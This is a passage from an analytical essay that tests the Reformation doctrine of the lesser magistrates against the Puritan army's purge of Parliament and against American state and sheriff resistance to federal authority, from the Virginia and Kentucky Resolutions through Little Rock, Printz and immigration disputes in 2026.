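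The army therefore needed to show that it, or the remaining Commons, was a magistrate. John Goodwin, a London minister who defended the purge, argued that the soldiers were not private men, because Parliament had commissioned them to protect the kingdom. But Parliament's commission gave them no power against Parliament itself. Grotius's objection applies to them far better than to a French governor or a German prince. Rutherford's theory does not support them either, since a colonel is not a judge and had not been asked to decide who should sit in the Commons.

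The second argument is better. Beza and the *Vindiciae* had both let a sounder minority act when the rest would not, and the members who stayed could claim to be that minority. But Beza reserved deposition for the Estates, and Parliament, their English counterpart, had just voted to negotiate. Letting a minority defend itself when the majority is idle is very different from letting it use soldiers to remove the majority and then issue orders in the name of the whole. Charles was also a prisoner, so the remaining members could not say, as Althusius required, that killing him was their only way to protect themselves.

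They could also point out that the Parliament of 1642 had itself been a remnant. Ferne had said so at the time, and Herle had answered that members who leave cannot complain if the rest carry on. That answer cannot help the army's case, because the members excluded in 1648 were forced out. Herle had also argued that Charles could not dissolve Parliament by illegal force, since "an injury cannot take away a right". By the same reasoning, the members excluded by Pride's soldiers still belonged to Parliament.

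So the Presbyterians read the doctrine correctly on its most important point, who may act. Their argument was weaker whenever they implied that no court could ever try a king, because Beza had given the Estates that power. A free Parliament that tried Charles after a proper vote would have had a respectable case under Beza's rules, although in England it would still have had to explain how it could try him without the Lords.

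Milton was right that Parliament's distinction between the king and his office had become very hard to maintain by 1648. But the full title of *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* gives the right to punish a tyrant to "any, who has the Power", if "the ordinary Magistrate have neglected, or deny'd to do it". Lutherans and Calvinists had insisted for more than a century that lesser magistrates lead any resistance, to avoid that conclusion.

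Ferne's prediction had come true within seven years, except that the multitude who told Parliament it had betrayed its trust were its own soldiers. Herle could call this a breach of his theory, but he had left people with no lawful remedy against a Parliament that misused its power. Rutherford had offered one by allowing the people who sent the members to recall them. The army could have used his argument if it had asked the voters, but it never did. It had good reason to think a free election would return men who wanted to restore the king.

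## American states and sheriffs against the federal government, 1798–2026

In January 1750 a Boston minister, Jonathan Mayhew, marked the anniversary of Charles I's execution with a sermon defending the war against him. He stressed that the resistance had come from "the LORDS and COMMONS of England" and not from a small party of private men. In *Whose Rebellion?*, Smith and Hall use this and similar sermons to argue that Calvinist teaching on resistance influenced the American Revolution. The legal historian John Witte traces these ideas further back, from John Adams to Beza and Althusius. Adams recommended Mayhew's sermon to anyone who wanted to understand the Revolution's principles.

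This is good evidence that Americans before 1776 knew Protestant arguments for resisting tyrants, but weaker evidence for the doctrine of the lesser magistrates, because the same ministers were relaxing the rule that officials must lead. Mayhew wrote in a footnote to the sermon that subjects are the proper judges of whether their rulers oppress them. In 1766 he added that in some circumstances nobody could well deny private men the right to take government into their own hands. American Creation's *John Calvin Taught Rebellion to Tyrants* (2010) points out that the colonial leaders said they were making a revolution, although they can be described as intermediate magistrates fighting in self-defence.

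The link to the doctrine is even weaker for the disputes between the states and the federal government that began in 1798. State officials have often done what a lesser magistrate might do, but they argued from the Constitution and rarely, if ever, from the reformers. Organised appeals to the doctrine by name began only in the twenty-first century. The resemblance before then does not prove that officials had learned the doctrine from anyone.

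### What Virginia and Kentucky meant by interposing

In 1798, as war with France loomed, Congress let the president expel foreigners he considered dangerous and made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison secretly drafted protests for the legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia. The Jack Miller Center's *Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions* includes both. Jefferson's makes the fuller argument.

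1. The states made the Constitution as a compact, or agreement, and gave the federal government only certain powers.
2. Any federal act that goes beyond those powers is void.
3. The federal government cannot be the final judge of its own powers, because its own discretion would then be their only limit.
4. The parties to the compact have no common judge, so each state may decide for itself when someone has broken the agreement and what to do about it.

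The Virginia legislators said that if the federal government made a "deliberate, palpable, and dangerous" use of powers it had never received, the states were "in duty bound, to interpose", meaning to put their own authority between the federal government and their people. In practice they declared the two laws unconstitutional and asked the other states to do the same. Jefferson's draft went further, claiming that a state could "nullify" such laws within its borders. But Kentucky toned the draft down, as *Living, Dead, and Undead* (Read and Allen, 2012) points out, and neither state proposed any action to stop federal officers. In 1799 the Kentucky legislators did call nullification the rightful remedy, but they also promised to "bow to the laws of the Union" and only entered a solemn protest.

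Seven northern states replied, all disapproving. Most said that the courts should judge federal laws. Rhode Island's legislators warned that if states disagreed about the Constitution's meaning, each could defend its opinion only by "the strength of its own arm". Massachusetts legislators feared that people caught between "two hostile jurisdictions" would eventually submit to some bold leader. Historians have usually concluded that Virginia and Kentucky stood alone, but in a 2015 article listed by the Jack Miller Center, Wendell Bird uses resolutions from Tennessee and Georgia to dispute this.

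Madison answered the critics in the Virginia General Assembly's *Report of 1800*. He explained that by "states" he meant the people of each state "in their highest sovereign capacity", not their governments. He argued that no court could stand above the people of the states, because they had made the compact. The judges had the last word over Congress and the president, but not over the people, who had given all three branches their powers. Otherwise the people would have no remedy if the courts joined in the abuse. Madison limited this right of final judgment to extraordinary cases that threatened the main purposes of the Constitution. He described the legislature's own declaration as only an expression of opinion that might lead voters, Congress or the judges to change their minds.

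Grotius's objection that a lesser magistrate is a private person in relation to his superior does not apply to this argument, because the people of a state are not the federal government's inferiors. For the same reason, Madison was not really defending resistance by lesser magistrates. His report comes closer to the doctrine near its end, where he recalls that supporters of the Constitution had promised that the state governments would stand between the people and the federal government and sound the alarm at any usurpation. This was roughly the task of an ephor, though Madison expected the states to protest without using force. The protest worked well enough, since Jefferson's party won the elections of 1800 and let the laws expire.

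### Calhoun's nullification and its imitators

In November 1832 a South Carolina state convention went beyond protest and declared the federal tariffs of 1828 and 1832 "null, void, and no law" within the state. It required officeholders to swear to enforce this decision, forbade appeals to the federal courts, and threatened secession if the federal government used force.

John C. Calhoun, then vice president, supplied the theory by arguing that sovereignty cannot be divided, that each state had kept all of its own, and that each was therefore the final judge of the Constitution within its borders. According to Constituting America's *John C. Calhoun (1782-1850)*, he held that only the people of a state, acting through a convention, could nullify a law, and that a legislature could not. Calhoun thus gave lesser officials less independence than Beza had, since they could block federal law only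 after the sovereign people of the state had told them to.

Calhoun's followers claimed Madison's support. In 1830 Madison denied that the Virginia Resolutions had mentioned any right of a single state "to arrest by force the operation of a law". He said the resolutions had called for the states to act together, by means the Constitution already provided. His report of 1800 mostly supports this account, although Calhoun could draw on its claim that the parties must judge "in the last resort".

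President Andrew Jackson denounced nullification, and Congress authorised him to use force. Congress also passed a compromise tariff in 1833, which ended the crisis. South Carolina had a poor case by the standards of the Reformation writers. The Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to levy tariffs, and the state complained that Congress had used this power to protect manufacturers. Beza had said that a king who taxes too heavily is not yet a tyrant.

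South Carolina's officials had already defied federal law to take away people's liberty. From 1822 the state jailed free black sailors while their ships were in Charleston harbour, in breach of a treaty with Britain, and the federal government failed to stop it. Calhoun later cited this as a successful case of nullification. The political scientist Keith Whittington, in an essay for Liberty Fund, calls nullification Calhoun's procedural means of protecting slavery.

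Wisconsin's officials used similar arguments for the opposite purpose. In 1854 abolitionists rescued Joshua Glover, a fugitive from slavery, from federal custody. The state's supreme court freed two of the rescuers, holding that the federal Fugitive Slave Act was unconstitutional because it denied alleged fugitives a trial. When the United States Supreme Court reversed this decision in 1859, Wisconsin's legislature declared the ruling void. This is probably the best American case for the doctrine, since hardly any injury is graver than enslavement without a trial. But private persons acted first and the magistrates protected them afterwards, the reverse of the order Beza required.

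Calhoun had already condemned northern laws that merely kept state officers from helping slave-catchers. In December 1860 South Carolina, which had nullified the tariff, put the northern states' refusal to return fugitive slaves first among its reasons for leaving the Union. Read and Allen argue that this inconsistency is inherent in the theory of nullification, because people who nullify a law believing that they alone read the Constitution correctly will seldom respect a state that reads it differently.

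### Interposition against school desegregation

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. James Kilpatrick, a newspaper editor in Richmond, Virginia, revived Calhoun's theory to oppose the decision, and several southern legislatures passed resolutions of interposition or declared *Brown* void. In September 1957, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent federal troops to escort them in.

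The Little Rock school board then asked for permission to postpone desegregation because of the disorder. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously refused. The justices reasoned that the Constitution is the supreme law and that the Court's task is to interpret it, so *Brown* bound every state. They added that state officials who defy the Constitution break their oath to support it. The official's oath, which Beza had used to show why an officer must oppose a lawless king, was now a reason for a governor not to oppose a court.

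The southern officials borrowed from Calhoun, not from Beza or the Magdeburg pastors, but their conduct is still a problem for the Reformation doctrine. A defender can reply that the doctrine condemns Faubus as the tyrant and that the president was doing a magistrate's duty. The doctrine gives a magistrate his authority so that he can protect the people in his care, and Faubus used soldiers against children he should have protected. Beza also let a subject wronged by a lower official appeal to a higher ruler, and black families in Little Rock did much the same when they went to the federal courts.

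This reply is correct but incomplete, because Faubus also claimed to be protecting his people. Most of the white voters who had elected him agreed, and southern states kept large numbers of black citizens from voting. Nothing in the older theory prevents an official from counting only some residents as his people. Magdeburg's pastors defended Lutherans and condemned Anabaptists, and Beza praised rulers who punished Catholics. The southern governors therefore exposed a weakness the theory had from the beginning. Resistance writers explained at length how a local official may protect people from a distant ruler, but said much less about who protects a minority from that official.

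Madison had offered a better answer in the 1780s, a "double security" in which the state and federal governments would each guard the people's rights against the other. The Constitution of his day provided only part of this, because most of its guarantees did not bind the states. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment made everyone born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, required the states to give all persons the equal protection of the laws, and let Congress enforce these provisions. Read and Allen conclude that the amendment is incompatible with nullification, since it would mean nothing if a state could stop Congress from enforcing it.

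A modern defender of the doctrine therefore also needs a rule that an official may interpose to stop an injury but never to keep his own power to inflict one. That rule would exclude Faubus but allow Wisconsin's judges to act. Under *Cooper*, by contrast, Wisconsin should have yielded to the Supreme Court in 1859, when the Court was helping to return people to slavery.

### The right not to help

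American law does allow one milder form of opposition. In 1993 Congress required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four, holding that Congress may not order state or local officers to administer a federal programme, a principle lawyers call the anti-commandeering rule.

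Under *Printz* a sheriff may decline to run the background check, but he may not stop a federal agent from running it or protect a dealer who breaks the federal law. The federal government can still enforce all its laws, but it has to use its own staff and money. The governor of Connecticut acted on the same idea in 1809, when he refused to let the state's militia enforce Jefferson's trade embargo but did not try to keep federal officers from enforcing it. The state's legislature, which had condemned the Virginia Resolutions ten years earlier, approved his refusal.

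SCOCAblog's *Applying the Youngstown Three-Scenario Model to Federalism Conflicts* notes that the rule does not apply when Congress regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in. For example, a state that runs a database may have to follow the same federal privacy law as a company.

Beza required his governor to protect the innocent as well as refuse to kill them. *Printz* covers only the refusal. It lets an official decline to help enforce a federal law without the penalty that people who disobeyed in the sixteenth century had to accept. This is a sensible compromise when a law is merely unwise. If the law is seriously unjust, withholding help may slow the federal government down, but it does not protect the victims.

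### The revival since 2013

In 2013 Matthew Trewhella, a Wisconsin pastor, self-published *The Doctrine of the Lesser Magistrates*. He and his supporters appeal to the Reformation by name. *The Lesser Magistrate Doctrine*, a page on the website that sells the English Magdeburg Confession, promotes his book as a "hopeful blueprint for freedom" for Americans who want to resist the federal government. Anna Rosensweig, a scholar of early modern France at the University of Rochester, found references to resistance theory "all over the place" while following local elections online in November 2022. She says far-right Christians have treated Trewhella's book as something like a manual.

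According to the website, God gives an official the right and duty to oppose any "unjust laws or decrees" from above him. The Magdeburg pastors set a much higher threshold, making resistance a duty only when a ruler set out to destroy right itself. Nearly every official thinks some law is unjust, so without the pastors' four degrees the doctrine could justify constant resistance.

Christians have other reasons for doubt. American Creation's *The Problem with Calvinist Resistance Theory* (2020) suggests in its subtitle that the problem is "John Calvin Himself". Calvin made an exception to his rule against resistance for officials whose task was to restrain kings, but a sheriff's usual task is to enforce the law and run the jail. Romans 13 is also harder to use against the federal government than against Charles V. If God ordains several authorities, they include federal judges, and the Constitution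 that sheriffs swear to support makes valid federal law supreme. A supporter can reply that an unconstitutional law is not valid, and Read and Allen grant that the Constitution does not specify who decides this. But a sheriff who decides it alone, and acts on his decision by force, claims more authority than Madison claimed for the legislature of Virginia.

The legal objection is that, since *Cooper*, a state official who blocks a federal law the courts have upheld is breaking the law himself. Some politicians who share the revival's complaints accept this. In 2011 Idaho's House of Representatives passed a bill that declared the federal health care reform void and invoked the state's power to "interpose", in language close to a model from the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that promotes nullification. The bill failed in the state Senate. One Republican leader there said he could not vote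 for it because he thought it was unconstitutional, although he thought the reform was as well.

Sheriffs have a weaker claim than states to resist the federal government. Calhoun's theory at least began from the fact that each state had ratified the Constitution, whereas counties did not ratify it and owe their existence and most of their powers to the state.

### Sheriffs and governors, 2025–2026

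The Constitutional Sheriffs and Peace Officers Association, which Richard Mack founded after his victory in *Printz*, holds that a sheriff's powers of law enforcement "supersede those of any agent, officer, elected official or employee" at any level of government, according to Democracy Docket's *What Happens When an Executive Ignores the Law?* The article also quotes a former Louisiana sheriff who thought his office was the closest thing to a king in the United States. A lesser magistrate normally obeys a superior, so a sheriff who outranks everyone in his county is not one, and the doctrine would require somebody to restrain him.

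In *Liberty Valance Goes to Washington*, Pishko (2026), a hostile critic of the movement, connects it with Mark Lamb, a former Arizona sheriff who was running for Congress as a Republican that August. She describes the movement as Christian nationalist and says its theory lets sheriffs enforce the law selectively.

In Washington State the conflict was between a sheriff and his own state. Early in 2026 the legislature was considering closer state control of elected sheriffs, and Keith Swank, the sheriff of Pierce County, objected that his authority came from the constitution and his voters. Greater Idaho's *Where is Oregon's Lesser Magistrate?*, published by a campaign to move parts of Oregon into Idaho, praised him as an example of the Reformation doctrine and asked for Oregon officials who would do the same. Swank did not draw the comparison himself, and by the campaign's own account he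 was neither ignoring the law nor calling for disorder. He was arguing against a bill, which would not have been considered resistance in the sixteenth century.

Democratic governors and mayors meanwhile opposed the federal government over immigration. They based their arguments on *Printz* and the powers of the states, not on the reformers. Many states and cities had laws limiting how much their officers could help with deportations. Executive Functions reported in the summer of 2026 that the Justice Department had sued Maryland over such a law, the latest of 21 actions against "sanctuary" jurisdictions.

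The sharpest conflict was in Minnesota, where the federal government sent between 3,000 and 4,000 agents in Operation Metro Surge. A federal grand jury also issued subpoenas to state and local officials, including Governor Tim Walz and the mayor of Minneapolis, Jacob Frey. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the federal judge Patrick Schiltz invalidated several of the subpoenas because he found they were part of an unconstitutional effort to make the officials give up their sanctuary policies. Madison had worried about what states could do if the courts joined in an abuse of power, but in this case a federal court protected local officials who had declined to help the federal government.

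New Jersey went a little further in February 2026, when Governor Mikie Sherrill barred immigration agents from the non-public parts of state property unless they had a judge's warrant. The New Republic's *DOJ Sues Dem Governor—and Misspells Her Name Over and Over Again* (2026) gives government offices as an example. The Justice Department sued on 23 February. Its complaint, reproduced by the blog Conservatively Speakin (2026), relied on a 2025 appeals court ruling against an earlier New Jersey law. The appeals court had held that the federal government may remove all obstacles to action within its own sphere. The district court's opinion of 4 September, *US v. New Jersey (2026)*, notes that Sherrill's order left public areas open to federal agents on the same terms as everyone else.

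Sherrill's order falls between refusing help and blocking enforcement. A state that keeps agents out of its own offices acts partly like any property owner, who can also ask to see a warrant. But it also makes federal arrests harder, as the Justice Department complained. The order would become resistance in the older sense only if state police used force to keep agents out, or if Sherrill extended it to buildings the state did not own.

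States may also prosecute federal agents who commit crimes. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Can States Prosecute Federal Officials?* explains that the Constitution protects agents who act reasonably within their duties, but not those who go beyond them. Vladeck, in *186. When Can States Prosecute Federal Officers?*, agrees that this immunity is less absolute than the administration has suggested. The Saxon jurists of 1530 similarly argued that a judge who exceeds his office becomes a private attacker. But a state has to prove its case in court, where the agent can claim immunity.

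In 2011 Republican legislators in Montana had tried something broader, proposing criminal penalties for federal officers who enforced federal gun laws on weapons made in the state. The bill, which failed, would have punished agents simply for doing their job, rather than for abuses of authority as in an ordinary prosecution.

Both sides could cite Jefferson's draft of 1798. Conservatives have quoted it for decades in favour of nullification, but it also says that foreigners from friendly nations live under the protection of the state where they reside, and that the president may not expel them on suspicion alone. Courts have long recognised broad federal power over immigration, so a governor could not win a case on that passage today. During an earlier dispute over sanctuary cities, the Tenth Amendment Center complained that people on the left and right both rely on the anti-commandeering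 rule while supporting federal efforts to weaken it.

### Who chooses which orders to obey

Two American writers on military ethics have debated this kind of selectiveness more directly. Graham Parsons, who taught at West Point, argued in Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* (2025) that officers may have to resist even a lawful order if it clearly threatens civil society. Smith (2025) answered in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination* that this standard sets no limit on disobedience. Smith warned that officers would obey the orders they liked and call the rest unconstitutional, and that the army might split into factions, each with its own reading of the law.

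Parsons had anticipated the objection. He said that an officer must judge by the standards of his profession, not by his own politics, and so might have to resist an order he favoured. An officer who resists should also accept the punishment. Others can't easily check the first condition, because people easily mistake their own opinions for professional duty. The second is more useful, because an officer who expects a court-martial has a strong reason to be sure of his case and leaves the final judgment to someone else.

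That safeguard works less well for elected officials. A sheriff who ignores a gun law his county dislikes may risk nothing and gain votes. Faubus won re-election after Little Rock. A better test for elected officials is whether they would defend the same refusal by an official of the other party. A governor who relies on *Printz* to withhold help with deportations has to accept that a sheriff may withhold help with federal gun laws.
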